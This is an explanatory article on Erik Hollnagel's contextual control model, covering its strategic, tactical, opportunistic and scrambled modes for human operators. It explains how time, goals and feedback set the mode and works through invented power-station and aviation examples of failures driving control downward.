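# Hollnagel's account of how control degrades from strategic to scrambled

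## What is the contextual control model, and what are its four control modes?

The contextual control model, or COCOM, describes how people and teams choose their next action while running something that keeps changing, such as a power station, an airliner or a rescue operation. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who specializes in the safety of such work, set it out in the book *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control* (1993). His central idea is that how a person chooses the next action depends more on the situation than on any fixed mental sequence. He sorted these ways of choosing into four control modes, which are, from most to least orderly, strategic, tactical, opportunistic and scrambled.

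"Control" has a plain engineering sense here. A person has control for as long as her actions keep events on the intended course or bring them back to it, and she loses it when events drift off and her actions no longer bring them back. (In writing about AI, "loss of control" usually means a system that escapes human oversight. Hollnagel's term has nothing to do with that.)

### What Hollnagel was arguing against

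Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, and in what way. Much of it developed around nuclear power, where assessors want to know how likely the operator is to fail, as well as the pumps and valves. Estimating this requires a model of what the operator does. The dominant models around 1990 were procedural, meaning they treated thought as a series of steps in a set order. In these models, the operator notices a signal, gathers observations, identifies the state of the plant, works out what it implies, settles on a goal, plans and acts.

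Hollnagel criticised procedural models of control, in particular the step-ladder model of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, 2001) reports his argument that we cannot assume operators control a plant by going through that ladder over and over. In its account of his case, procedural models fail to explain how flexible and varied operators are, and they leave out the environment, which keeps changing while the operator thinks. Rasmussen's ladder has shortcuts that let an experienced operator jump from a familiar signal straight to a familiar action, but they don't answer Hollnagel's objection, because they are still departures from a standard route and he objected to the standard route itself.

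People often do work through recognisable sequences, which Hollnagel attributed to the environment and the person's goal, both of which vary. For example, pilots lower the landing gear before they touch down because landing an aircraft requires it. A researcher who watched a hundred landings would record a very regular sequence but learn little about how pilots think.

If a model divides an operator's work into fixed steps, an analyst can easily say where things went wrong, for example that the operator missed the signal or misread the state of the plant. This is harder if everything depends on context, because an analyst can then explain any behaviour after the fact. Hollnagel guards against this by limiting the model to four control modes, each with its own distinguishing features.

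### A cycle with three parts

Hollnagel used a loop instead of the ladder. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, trace it to psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle (1976) and describe it for an airline crew. The crew's understanding of the situation leads to an action on the aircraft. That action, outside events and disturbances produce new events and feedback, which change the crew's understanding and lead to the next action. The loop has no first step. Each action builds on earlier ones and involves some expectation of what will happen next, so the crew reacts and anticipates at the same time.

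Later versions of the model put people and their equipment into the control loop together. As Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012) explain in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, Hollnagel and his collaborators call this combination a joint cognitive system, and the equipment can be anything from a hammer to an autopilot. How the combination performs matters much more than what each person is thinking, so researchers can use the same four modes for a lone operator, a cockpit crew or the staff of an emergency command post.

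Hollnagel divided the model itself into competence, control and constructs.

Competence is what a person has ready to use, and Stanton and colleagues describe it as two stores. The "activity set" holds the actions an operator can carry out that make sense in the present context. The "template set" holds the plans, procedures, rules and rules of thumb that can guide those actions.

Control is how a person chooses what to do. In Hollnagel's view, operators construct a course of action as they go, from what the situation offers and what they are able to do, rather than following a sequence fixed in advance. He called planning the essence of control, which is why looking ahead is a large part of how the modes are defined.

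*Modelagem da acao humana*, a set of Portuguese slides based on a 2000 work by Hollnagel, defines constructs as what a person knows or assumes about the situation in which she acts. According to the slides, information-processing psychologists would call these representations, schemas or mental models. For example, an operator's assumption that a certain alarm is always false is a construct, and it will affect what she does whether or not it is correct.

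Two operators with the same training and the same beliefs about the plant can still behave very differently. In the contextual control model, Hollnagel attributes this difference to control.

### The four modes

The modes differ most clearly in their event horizon, meaning how far ahead a person looks when choosing what to do next. Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues (2005), in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, quote Hollnagel's definitions from 1993. In strategic control the person looks well ahead and works towards higher-level goals. In tactical control she looks past the most pressing needs, but the actions she considers are still close extrapolations from the present situation. In opportunistic control she hardly looks ahead, and chooses the next action from the current context alone, mostly from whatever stands out in it. In scrambled control the choice of action is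 "completely unpredictable or random".

Stanton and colleagues describe how the four modes appear in control rooms. A strategic operator has an overall view of the task and considers how her actions relate to the conditions they depend on. A tactical operator plans short-term actions using known rules and procedures, though much of what she does still depends on the immediate situation and the display in front of her. An opportunistic operator is short of time or knowledge, so she follows the alarms and lights and falls back on habit. Control becomes scrambled in a sudden emergency that the operator does not recognise or has no experience of. She may act impulsively or even panic, and she makes most of her errors in this mode. Calling her actions "random" is probably too strong in most such cases, since even a panicking operator tends to press buttons on the panel that is flashing.

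Opportunistic control is not always a sign of trouble. An operator who faces something unusual may deliberately try one thing and then another to find out what is going on. Stanton and colleagues call this explorative control.

Twelve years after the first book, Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods put the modes into a table in *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005). Lindbom and colleagues reproduce it, and in slightly different words it runs:

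| Mode | Goals pursued | Subjectively available time | Evaluation of the outcome | What the choice of action rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models of the situation, or predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but a limited number | Adequate | Detailed | Plans, or past experience |
| Opportunistic | One, or two that compete | Barely adequate | Concrete | Habit, or association |
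| Scrambled | A single one, which may have nothing to do with the task | Too little | Rudimentary | Nothing: the choice is random |

Subjectively available time is the time a person believes she has left, and she can be wrong about it. Evaluation of outcome is how carefully she checks what her last action did. It can be elaborate, where she compares the result with what she had predicted, or rudimentary, where she may notice little more than whether an alarm has stopped.

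The table is hard to apply. Lindbom and colleagues sorted the signs of the modes into those an observer can see and those an observer cannot. The visible signs are how much information a team seeks, whether it compares options, whether it follows a procedure and whether a strong signal such as an alarm captures its attention. All four columns of the table are among the hidden signs, so anyone who wants to say which mode a team is in has to infer it from behaviour or ask the team afterwards, and both methods leave room for argument. The number of goals has been especially difficult to use. Woltjer and colleagues, who classified airline crews in a flight simulator, did not make it a main indicator because they found it too hard to determine.

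### One alarm, four ways of handling it

An operator in the control room of a small power station hears an alarm because the tank that feeds water to the boiler is running low. If the tank empties, the boiler shuts down.

In strategic control, she starts with the trend in the water level, which has been falling slowly since her shift began. At this rate the water will last two hours, but the station has to raise its output in the evening, which will draw more water, so she has less time than that. She suspects a clogged filter at the inlet. She considers whether to start the standby pump or change the filter now while demand is low, taking into account the evening's output and the wear on the pump. She works out how fast the level should recover, then has the filter changed. When the level recovers more slowly than she calculated, she looks for a second fault.

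In tactical control, the operator follows a familiar procedure for low tank level without thinking ahead to the evening. She checks the inlet valve, starts the standby pump, and confirms that the level rises within ten minutes. She also watches the boiler pressure, as the procedure requires. When the tank fills, she records it in the log.

In opportunistic control, three other alarms are sounding, and the operator thinks she has just about enough time to deal with them all. The tank alarm is the loudest. Starting the standby pump cleared it last week, so she starts the pump, sees the level rise and turns to the next alarm. If the cause this time is a leak, the pump will hide it for a while.

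In scrambled control, she believes the boiler is about to shut down. She starts the pump and then stops it, reopens a valve she has just closed, and doesn't watch the level long enough to see whether it is rising or falling. Her only goal by now may be to stop the noise, which would not correct the level in the tank.

She is equally competent in all four versions, with the same knowledge of the procedure and the pump. She starts the pump in three of them, so an observer could tell little about her control mode from that single action. The observer would also need to know why she started it and whether she checked what it did.

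### Regions on a continuum

Hollnagel thought of control as a continuous dimension, from a high degree of control to little or none. The four modes are regions along it, so a person need not be fully in one mode. Feigh and colleagues had people rate their own control from 1 to 10, with scrambled at 1, opportunistic at 4, tactical at 7 and strategic at 10, which let them choose ratings in between. Woltjer and colleagues also allowed for grades between the modes in their measurements.

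Some versions of the model also split tactical control into attended and unattended forms. In the attended form, a person follows a plan carefully, perhaps because the task is important or not quite routine. In the unattended form, she knows the task so well that she follows the plan with little attention, although she has time to give it more. The two forms can look equally orderly to an observer until something unusual happens.

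### How the modes differ from Rasmussen's levels

Readers who know the field may take the modes to be new labels for Rasmussen's better-known division of behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and practised, like keeping a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as starting the standby pump when the tank is low. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, and the person has to reason from her understanding of how the plant works.

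Rasmussen's levels classify behaviour by the mental processing that produces it, whereas Hollnagel's modes classify it by how far ahead the person looks and how orderly the result is, without specifying the processing involved. The same level can therefore occur with different modes. A driver can steer entirely by skill while following a route she chose to avoid a road closure an hour away, which makes her behaviour skill-based and her control strategic. An operator with an unknown fault and two minutes left may have to reason from first principles, but do so by seizing on whatever stands out on the display. Rule-based behaviour and tactical control resemble each other because both rely on known procedures, but scrambled control has no counterpart among Rasmussen's levels.

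Hollnagel and Rasmussen knew each other's work firsthand. With Pedersen, they had written *Notes on Human Performance Analysis*, a report from the Danish national laboratory at Risø that proposed a common framework for combining observations of nuclear operators from real and simulated plants.

### Is a higher mode a better one?

The names of the modes suggest that strategic control is the best, and in 1993 Hollnagel cautiously agreed. In the passage that Feigh and colleagues quote, he wrote that strategic control "should provide" more efficient and robust performance and so be "the ideal to strive for". Lindbom and colleagues, however, write that Hollnagel and Woods do not suggest in their 2005 book that any mode is preferable to another. How much control a team needs depends on the context, and moving between modes is one of the ways it adapts to stay resilient in a complex environment.

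Feigh and colleagues argue for the second view. Looking ahead, comparing options and checking results all take time, and someone who insists on doing them without enough time may finish with nothing usable, when a cruder approach would have produced a decent answer. On their account, the best mode is the one that fits the situation, and a person who misjudges how much time she has can choose a mode that is too high or too low.

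Feigh and colleagues' evidence comes from 16 undergraduates who played the manager of a small airline with a disrupted schedule. The students had 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes to find a new schedule that stranded as few passengers as possible, and afterwards they rated their own control. As expected, some of the poorer solutions came from students who called their control scrambled. But many came from students who called it tactical, in the 3- and 13-minute runs, or opportunistic, in the 8-minute runs. Feigh and colleagues suggest that some of these students were over-optimistic and tried for a higher mode than they had time for.

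That is plausible for three minutes but less so for thirteen, the second-longest time limit in the experiment. The students were also novices rating themselves, and the overall comparison found no reliable difference in performance between the modes. When the researchers compared the modes in pairs, only opportunistic and scrambled control differed. The mismatch idea is a sensible interpretation of mixed results, but this experiment does not establish it.

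Other results favour the older view that performance is worse in the lower control modes. Feigh and colleagues themselves cite Jobidon and colleagues (2004), who concluded that time pressure and the lower modes that came with it led to poorer performance. Among the airline crews that Woltjer and colleagues studied, tactical and strategic control was associated with the performance that industry experts wanted.

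The two positions are compatible. The 1993 sentence describes what strategic control achieves when a person has the resources for it, and the later reading is about what to do when she doesn't. Lindbom and colleagues also keep at least part of the ranking, since the same paper treats opportunistic and scrambled control as forms that loss of control takes in an emergency. The modes are ordered by how much control a person has, but whether she should try to move up at a given moment depends on what she would have to give up to do so.

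### From the 1993 book to the present

When Hollnagel published the contextual control model, the contextual approach had no agreed way to turn a description of the situation into the probability of failure that risk assessments needed. Five years later, Hollnagel (1998) offered a method in *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, which built the model into a procedure for analysts. According to *CREAM*, an introduction Hollnagel wrote in about 2002, the analyst identifies the parts of a job that depend on thinking, determines the conditions under which that thinking becomes less reliable, appraises what this means for the safety of the whole system, and proposes improvements. An investigator can also use the procedure to trace an accident back to its causes. Versions for road traffic and ships' bridges followed, called DREAM and BREAM.

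The 2005 book moved the model out of reliability analysis and into cognitive systems engineering, the study of people and technology as joint systems. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* names Hollnagel and Woods as the originators of that field. The book also contains the extended control model, whose four layers are easy to confuse with the four modes. The layers are activities, and a crew in any of the four modes may be doing several of them at once. In the examples of Woltjer and colleagues, a crew sets a destination (targeting), checks the flight path (monitoring), recognizes that a lower speed is needed ahead (regulating) and adjusts the speed (tracking).

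Woltjer and colleagues, citing statements Hollnagel made in 2022, report that he now calls CREAM, his own reliability method, "obsolete" but still finds cognitive systems engineering "very much relevant". He had already reached that verdict on CREAM by 2012, when he gave three reasons for it in a disclaimer at the end of his introduction to the method. CREAM concentrates on how actions fail, whereas he would now study how performance varies in both success and failure. It examines one component of the system, the human, in isolation. It also indirectly supports the concept of "error", which he considers theoretically empty. He adds that "cognitive reliability" was a misleading oversimplification, and that his later functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is in a way what CREAM could have been had he known more at the time.

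The control modes hold up fairly well against this criticism. His first two complaints don't directly apply to them, because the modes cover orderly performance as well as breakdown, and researchers have applied them to people and equipment together since 2005. Woltjer and colleagues still consider both control models central to Hollnagel's version of cognitive systems engineering.

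## How do time, goals and feedback set the control mode?

Two operators with the same training can run the same plant in different control modes, and Hollnagel's explanation starts with time. To act in an orderly way, an operator has to work out what is happening, decide what to do and do it while the process keeps changing. Goals, familiarity with the situation and feedback matter largely because they change how long this takes.

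### Time needed and time available

Hollnagel gave the contextual control model two time parameters, the time to evaluate the situation (TE) and the time to select an action (TS), and set them against the time available (TA). Carrying out the action also takes time, so the full sum has a third term, the time to perform it (TP). A person has enough time for orderly control if

TE + TS + TP ≤ TA

The time available runs until the action must have taken effect, which is later than when the operator must start it. If a pump runs for two minutes before water reaches the tank, the operator has to count those two minutes in the time to perform the action (TP). The slack is the time available minus the time needed.

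Suppose the power-station operator has 12 minutes before her feed-water tank runs dry. She needs 4 minutes to read the trend and check the inlet valve, 3 to weigh the standby pump against other remedies, and 3 to start the pump and get water through. This takes 10 minutes in total, leaving 2 to spare. If a leak will empty the tank in 6 minutes, she is 4 minutes short. Changing a clogged filter might take 25 minutes, which is too long in either case, so lack of time can rule out a remedy before she compares it with others.

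The sum only adds up durations and doesn't require a fixed order, so it differs from the step-by-step models that Hollnagel rejected, though it looks a little like them. The operator could start the pump first and read the trend while it runs, and would then need less than the full 10 minutes. The inequality also doesn't determine the control mode. Hollnagel and Woods describe the time in each mode only in words, from abundant to too little, so an analyst can't tell from their description how many minutes of slack separate strategic from tactical control.

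### What gives way when time is short

An operator who is 4 minutes short has to save time, and evaluation is an easy place to start. Lindbom and colleagues write that a team with unlimited time can seek information extensively and without filtering it, but a team with little time seeks little or none. The operator might read the present water level and ignore the trend, which cuts TE from 4 minutes to 1. She can also spend less time checking her last action, and the less she checks, the lower the mode her control resembles.

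She can also stop comparing options and take the first acceptable one. Neerincx and colleagues describe this through evidence accumulation models, in which a person decides once the evidence for an option reaches a threshold. Time pressure may lower the threshold, which makes decisions faster but potentially less accurate. If the operator also cuts TS from 3 minutes to 1, she needs 5 minutes and has 6, so she can act before the tank is dry. She saves the same two minutes whether she starts the pump because it was the first thing that came to mind or because the procedure for a low tank requires it, but her control is opportunistic in the first case and still tactical in the second.

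Carrying out the steps less carefully saves her less time, because the pump won't fill the tank any faster if she hurries. She can skip confirming that a valve has opened, or try to do two things at once. If she starts interrupting her own actions, as in scrambled control, she will probably lose more time than she gains.

The remaining way to economise is to give up some goals. One of the airline crews that Woltjer and colleagues observed in a Boeing 747 simulator did this after birds struck the aircraft as it climbed away from an abandoned landing. One engine failed, and two others surged and stalled until the pilots reduced thrust. The crew limited its goals and acted quickly with little discussion. The researchers classified its handling of the engines as opportunistic, yet it carried out four of the seven actions that industry experts wanted to see. One crew in tactical control and another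 whose control was mainly strategic also carried out four.

Other crews changed the time available. One extended its planning horizon and bought time during its second approach, and the researchers judged that its time went from adequate to abundant. Another turned towards the runway early, while it still had damaged engines to deal with, which left it short of time. It managed one of the seven actions. A third crew discussed the engines at length without reaching a decision, so TE used up nearly all of TA in the inequality and left too little time to choose and act.

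These cases illustrate the inequality well, but they don't test it. Two of the researchers judged how much time each crew seemed to have, how it evaluated events and what it based its actions on, and then derived the control mode from those judgements. Time and mode therefore agree partly because of how the researchers assigned the mode. Only the experts' scores came from a separate assessment.

### Time as a person judges it

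Hollnagel's model uses subjectively available time, meaning the time a person thinks she has, because a deadline she doesn't know about can't affect how she chooses her next action, although it will affect whether that action works. According to Stanton and colleagues, her estimate depends on the time she actually has, how fast the process is changing, her competence, the support she gets from her organisation and the interface in front of her. A display that counts down to an empty tank would help her estimate the time better than one that only shows the current level.

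She can also misjudge the time needed. If she thinks a filter change takes 10 minutes and it takes 25, the effect is the same as overestimating the time available by 15 minutes, because she judges whether she has enough time by comparing the two estimates.

Suppose she has 12 minutes but believes she has 5. She skips the trend, starts the pump and misses the leak, although she had time to look for it. She may never find out that she hurried needlessly. If she instead overestimates her time, she works thoroughly and methodically until she discovers she has 2 minutes left for work she had planned to do in 10. This second error is harder for an observer to spot, because until then her work looks like good strategic or tactical control.

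In the second simulator experiment by Woltjer and colleagues, crews took off from Amsterdam in an Airbus A330 and soon had engine trouble and a lightning strike, while a storm approached the airport they had left. Some crews got stuck on short-term matters such as the engines and the descent path. They discussed where to land only when they were already close to Amsterdam, where the bad weather caught them by surprise. The crews that diverted to Brussels gathered information about the longer term early on. The Amsterdam crews may simply not have thought about how much time they had, rather than overestimated it.

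Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich tested the subjective part of the model more directly in *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026). They had 37 people play an air traffic control game over three sessions and at four levels of difficulty, and answer questionnaires about their control mode and the mental resources they felt they had available. These perceived resources fell as the task became harder and rose with experience. Participants who felt they had more resources used modes that involved more planning. The statistical analysis indicated that difficulty affected control mode at least partly by changing perceived resources, as one would expect if people choose how to act based on the resources they believe they have.

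However, mental resources include more than time, and both measures came from questionnaires. Someone who feels they are doing well may give high ratings on both. The link is evidence for Hollnagel's mechanism, but the evidence would be stronger if observers had judged the modes independently.

Kim and colleagues also found that performance declined when participants chose planful modes even though they felt short of resources. This supports the suggestion by Feigh and colleagues that a mode can be too high for the situation. Their explanation, over-optimism, doesn't fit here because the air traffic players planned despite reporting few resources. A person's estimate of her resources therefore influences her mode without fully determining it.

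### How goals add to the time needed

Each goal adds to the time an operator needs. If she wants to keep the tank full, the boiler pressure steady and the evening's output on schedule, she has three things to evaluate and may have to choose and carry out a separate action for each. Sometimes one action serves two goals, which saves time.

Switching between goals adds to an operator's load. Neerincx, in *Cognitive Task Load Analysis*, divides the load on operators of process control systems into three parts: the share of their time that is occupied, the level of information processing the work requires, and the number of switches between sets of tasks. Two equally busy operators can therefore have different loads if one has to keep changing tasks. Neerincx doesn't express the load from switching in minutes, but an operator who returns to the tank after ten minutes with the boiler has to find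 out how the tank has changed, and this adds to TE.

An operator whose goals conflict must also choose between them. For example, in the gas network that Stanton and colleagues simulated for teams of four, each person ran one area. She had to keep the pressure between 10 and 38 bar, but as close to 10 as possible. She also had to make little use of the gas holder, avoid changes in the overall flow and end the day with as much gas in stock as at the start.

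When demand for gas rose, she could draw on the gas stored in the pipes, empty some of the holder or increase the supply. Drawing on the pipes lowered the pressure and ran down the stock, and emptying the holder conflicted with the aim of using it sparingly. Increasing the supply changed the overall flow, which carried heavy financial penalties unless she arranged for another area to make an opposite change. The best solutions required coordination, which also takes time. The work of reconciling goals can grow faster than their number, because three goals form three pairs that might conflict and five form ten.

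This suggests that more goals push a person towards a lower mode. Yet in the table by Hollnagel and Woods, people in strategic control pursue several goals and people in scrambled control pursue one. The two claims fit together if we separate the goals a situation imposes from those a person actually pursues. The gas network imposes all five aims whether or not anyone attends to them. They add to the time needed, and if she runs short of time, she pursues fewer of them. Lindbom and colleagues write that when time is very limited, there is only enough for one basic goal, such as staying physically unharmed. The number of goals imposed is therefore partly a cause of the mode and the number pursued is partly a result, which may be one reason why Woltjer and colleagues found the number of goals so hard to use as a sign of the mode.

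Goals can also change. In a paper in the conference volume edited by Johnson (2002), *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*, Björn Johansson, Hollnagel and Åsa Granlund describe a team fighting a forest fire. At first the team wants to put the fire out, so it drops as much water as it can. If the wind changes, it may have to concentrate on evacuating people instead. Its members have to agree on the new goal, and if nobody states it clearly, they will act on their own local interpretations. Reaching agreement takes time that a lone operator would not need, and the wind may well change when the team has the least time to spare.

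### Familiar situations and ready plans

Familiarity mostly shortens the time needed to evaluate events (TE). Johansson and colleagues compare two drivers in a car with low tyre pressure. The novice is so busy with the basic work of driving that she doesn't notice the slight noise and unsteadiness, while the experienced driver recognises them because they mean something to her.

A ready plan shortens TS, the time needed to select an action. A fire brigade at an ordinary apartment fire may know well what to do and have little need to compare alternatives, because someone worked out the plan earlier. Tactical control can therefore be quick as well as orderly.

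Lindbom and colleagues point out that a team with too little time to assess the situation can't follow a proper procedure, even if one exists. An operator who cuts her evaluation too short may not know which procedure to open, and so lose the time it would have saved her. Familiarity can also mislead her. If a low tank looks just like last week's, she will immediately take it for the same problem, which may be a mistake.

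Plans don't cover every situation. Hollnagel (2024), in *Staying in Nested Loops*, notes that people write procedures for the limited set of events that have already happened and those they can imagine, whereas the events that may still happen are potentially unlimited. In the A330 experiment, the scenario's designers created such a gap by inventing a fault that appears in no aircraft manual. It affected the autothrust, the system that controls engine power automatically. Crews could look up the oil temperature warning, but they had to work out the autothrust fault for themselves.

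### How feedback tells a person whether the plan still holds

Feedback shows a person whether the process is in the state she intended. If it isn't, Hollnagel writes, she can use the difference to predict what each possible action would do and choose a correction. A match matters just as much for the time budget, because it shortens the next evaluation. An operator who expects the tank level to recover within ten minutes, and sees it recovering, knows that her plan still holds and needs only a glance at the next check. If the level isn't rising, she has to work out again what is wrong and spend the full TE doing so.

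An operator who starts a pump can recognize that the level is recovering suspiciously slowly only if she expected it to rise faster. If she started the pump out of habit, she could watch the same recovery and learn only that the level is rising.

When feedback is delayed, she can either wait for the result, which uses up available time, or act again without knowing what her first action did. Hollnagel writes that many psychological studies have found worse performance when feedback is delayed, although he doesn't name any. Participants in the gas network had a related difficulty. They learned of a change in demand only after it had happened, so they had to catch up from the start.

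Feedback can also be prompt but ambiguous. Johansson and colleagues emphasise that when a process changes on its own, it is hard for the operator to judge which changes she caused. If the water level rises after she starts the pump, the pump may be working, or the boiler may have begun to draw less water. To find out, she has to check the boiler or wait for a second reading, and both take time. The invented autothrust fault was worse because the crew could try the same thing twice and get different results. The system worked in modes that kept thrust constant, but when the crew set it to control speed, it either switched off or refused to engage.

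The quality of feedback depends partly on the kind of process. Engineers design a power station together with its sensors and alarms, whereas the commander at a forest fire has to find her own "sensors", whose information is often late, incomplete or of lower quality. Johansson and colleagues describe a paradox that applies to both. A controller's job is to remove variation, but she also learns from variation how well she is working. An operator who holds the water level more steadily therefore learns less about how to hold it better.

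Limited evaluation of outcomes is a sign of opportunistic or scrambled control, and it can also keep a person in those modes. An operator who starts the pump and turns to the next alarm without watching the tank level doesn't know whether her plan still works. When she looks at the tank again, she has to start over or react to whatever stands out. She may also miss that the level is recovering, and so act as if she had minutes when she has an hour.

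The 747 crews fit this account. On the second approach, one crew evaluated, double-checked and followed through on its actions, and scored 75% on the experts' list. Another discussed nothing, made a rudimentary evaluation and aimed to land, and scored zero. More generally, Woltjer and colleagues found that weaker crews had difficulty following up their own decisions and observations. But the recordings don't show whether a shortage of time caused the limited checking or resulted from it.

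## How can one failure push performance into a lower mode?

In Hollnagel's model, a failed action uses up time, having less time lowers the control mode, and a lower mode makes the next action more likely to fail. For example, an operator who is short of time may check her work badly, which can leave her with even less time. A successful action can reverse this cycle.

Stanton and colleagues summarise a loop from Hollnagel's 1993 book in which a person already in scrambled control feels that she has no time. If her next action is wrong, she has even less time, her goal is further away, and she starts to panic. If it is right, she is closer to her goal, feels that she has more time, and moves up the continuum of control. This example covers only the bottom of the scale, but Hollnagel treats time as a main influence on every mode, so a failure should also be able to move a person from tactical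 to opportunistic control.

### What a failure does to the time budget

Suppose the power-station operator starts the standby pump to refill her tank, but the water level keeps falling. She has spent minutes evaluating, choosing and acting, so she now has less time to do the same work. A successful action would also have taken time, but it would have left her with less work to do.

The operator probably has more work after the failure, because it adds repair to her goals. Johansson and colleagues distinguish deflection, which limits the immediate consequences of a malfunction, from correction, which is recovery from it. A pump that runs without drawing water may overheat, so she has to stop it before she looks for the fault, and she still has to refill the tank.

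The failure also casts doubt on her plan, so she has to redo at least part of her evaluation. Lindbom and colleagues point out that unexpected events can leave a team short of time by disrupting the plans it is carrying out. The failure of an action the plan relied on is one such event.

Her slack therefore shrinks because she has less time and needs more of it. If she started with an hour to spare, this hardly matters, and she can investigate the pump as carefully as she investigated the tank. Johansson and colleagues equate success in control with detecting unwanted deviations and recovering from them, so an occasional failure is part of normal work. A failure lowers the mode only if it leaves her too little slack to recover without hurrying.

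If she has to hurry, she will probably save time by evaluating less. She might notice that a valve near the pump is closed and open it without asking whether a colleague closed it for a reason. Her next action is then based on less information, so it is more likely to fail. She will also be slower to notice if it does, because she is checking results less. A failure discovered after ten minutes usually has worse consequences than one discovered after one minute, so a lower mode can make failures more serious as well as more frequent.

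A failed attempt necessarily uses up time. It is less certain that people respond by evaluating less, and that they then fail more often, because these are claims about behaviour. An operator might instead drop a goal or ask a colleague for help.

A person's control mode depends on how much time she believes she has, so the loop can also lag behind events. An operator who doesn't know that the pump has failed stays in the same mode while the tank empties. The failure can push her into a lower mode only after she finds out.

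### How success reverses the loop

If the water level rises instead, the operator's plan has worked and she doesn't have to evaluate it again. The filling tank also gives her extra minutes before the boiler would shut down. She can use them to find out what set off her other alarms instead of silencing them one by one, which makes her next action more likely to succeed. Lindbom and colleagues count this kind of recovery as part of control, which they describe as the ability to keep a mode despite disturbances and regain it after losing it.

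Operators usually regain control more slowly than they lose it. If a step takes exactly as long as the operator planned, her slack doesn't change. She gains slack only if she finishes early, postpones the deadline or finds that she can skip something else. A failed step reduces her slack by all the time she spent on it, and she may need several successes to make up for it. However, according to Stanton and colleagues' summary, being nearer the goal makes a person feel that she has more time, so a success could move the operator to a higher mode even if her slack is unchanged.

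### Why this is different from tiring

The loop depends on an operator's recent results and the slack she has left. Tiredness, which depends on the hours she has worked, may well make performance worse too, but Hollnagel does not claim that control declines steadily the longer people work. An operator in her third hour who has just had three successes may be in better control than a colleague whose first action of the shift failed. Stanton and colleagues, whose teams ran the simulated gas network for about an hour, found no gradual deterioration over the session.

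Averaging across operators can make abrupt losses of control look like slow fatigue. If ten operators each lose control abruptly at different times in a shift and don't regain it, their average falls in small steps, although none of them declined slowly. To tell the two patterns apart, a researcher has to follow individuals and see whether their control drops after failures.

### An invented example with three steps

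All the numbers in this example are invented. An operator has 30 minutes to complete three steps. Each step takes 8 minutes (3 to evaluate, 1 to select and 4 to perform) and has a 10% chance of failing, regardless of how the others went. If a step fails, she needs 2 minutes to diagnose the failure before she can repeat the step.

The three steps take 24 minutes, which leaves 6 to spare. Diagnosing a failure and repeating the step would take 10 minutes, more than she has left. To finish on time while evaluating every step, she has to get all three right the first time, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%.

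Suppose the first step fails. The attempt took 8 minutes and the diagnosis takes 2, so she has 20 minutes left for the same 24 minutes of work. If she drops evaluation, each step takes 5 minutes and all three take 15, but the chance of failure rises to 30% per step. She would have 5 minutes to spare, but diagnosing and repeating a failed step would take 7. She therefore again needs three successes in a row, and the chance of that is now 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%.

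If a colleague can gain her 4 minutes, perhaps by reducing the boiler's demand for water, she has the full 24 minutes the work takes. She can again evaluate every step, and her chance of success returns to 73%. The fall to 34% therefore comes entirely from the hurried way of working that the failure forced on her.

| Situation | Minutes left | Minutes needed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
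| At the start, evaluating every step | 30 | 24 | 73% |
| After the failure, evaluating every step | 20 | 24 | 0% |
| After the failure, evaluating no step | 20 | 15 | 34% |
| After the failure, evaluating one step of the three | 20 | 18 | 44% |
| After the failure and a gain of 4 minutes, evaluating every step | 24 | 24 | 73% |

Dropping evaluation is still better than evaluating every step, which would certainly make her miss the deadline. But she drops more than she needs to, since she is only 4 minutes short and dropping all evaluation saves 9. If she evaluates one step and skips it on the other two, she has a 44% chance of succeeding by the deadline. People probably don't ration their attention this carefully, since someone who has started to hurry may hurry through everything.

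If she had started with 34 minutes instead of 30, she could have diagnosed and repeated one failed step without hurrying, and her chance of finishing would have been 95%.

The result also depends on the 2 minutes of diagnosis. If she could see immediately that a short step had failed and try again, one repeat would fit into her 5 spare minutes, and her chance after the first failure would be 65% instead of 34%. Quick attempts with little thought can be a good strategy when failures are obvious and have minor consequences.

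### When does the loop run away?

The three-step job ends after half an hour, but a power station keeps running, and its operator's slack can rise and fall many times in a shift. Suppose each success adds s minutes to her slack, each failure takes away c minutes, and an action fails with chance p. On average, her slack then changes with each action by

(1 − p)s − pc = s − p(s + c)

This is negative, meaning that her slack falls on average, once

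p > s / (s + c)

Suppose, for example, that the schedule allows 9 minutes for a step that takes 8, so a success gains her 1 minute. A failure loses her 9 minutes, because she spends 8 on the attempt and 1 on diagnosis and still has the step to do. With s = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 10%, since nine successes then make up for one failure. If 5% of her actions fail, she gains half a minute per action on average, and if 15% fail, she loses half a minute.

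If the failure chance stayed at 15%, her slack would shrink at a steady pace. In Hollnagel's loop, though, the failure chance rises as slack falls. Suppose it is 5% when she has 20 minutes of slack, 10% when she has 10, and 20% when she has none. At 10 minutes, her average gains and losses cancel out. With more than that, her slack tends to grow, and grows faster as the failure chance falls. If it drops below 10 minutes, it tends to shrink, which raises the failure chance and speeds up the loss.

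Ten minutes is therefore a tipping point. An operator with 12 minutes of slack who fails once drops to 3 minutes, where she can expect to lose more. An operator who starts with 20 drops to 11 and can still expect to recover, but if she immediately failed again, she would have only 2 left.

These are averages, so an operator on the good side can still have a run of failures, and an operator with 3 minutes can recover if her next eight actions all succeed. The derivation also assumes that she notices each failure at once, that her chance of failure depends only on her slack, and that s and c stay the same.

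The values of s and c probably change, because an operator who drops evaluation finishes each step sooner. If the schedule still allows 9 minutes and a step takes 5, a success gains her 4 minutes, and a failure loses her 6 because it adds a minute of diagnosis. The threshold rises from 10% to 40%. At the 30% failure chance of the three-step example, she would gain a minute per action on average, so her slack would recover even though she fails three times as often as before. The operator in that example couldn't benefit, because she had no time to repeat a failed step.

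So the loop keeps getting worse only if a lower mode adds more failures than its speed can make up for. Opportunistic control may often be fast enough to stop the decline. Scrambled control probably can't stop it, because someone who starts a pump, stops it and starts it again acts quickly but gets no closer to finishing the task.

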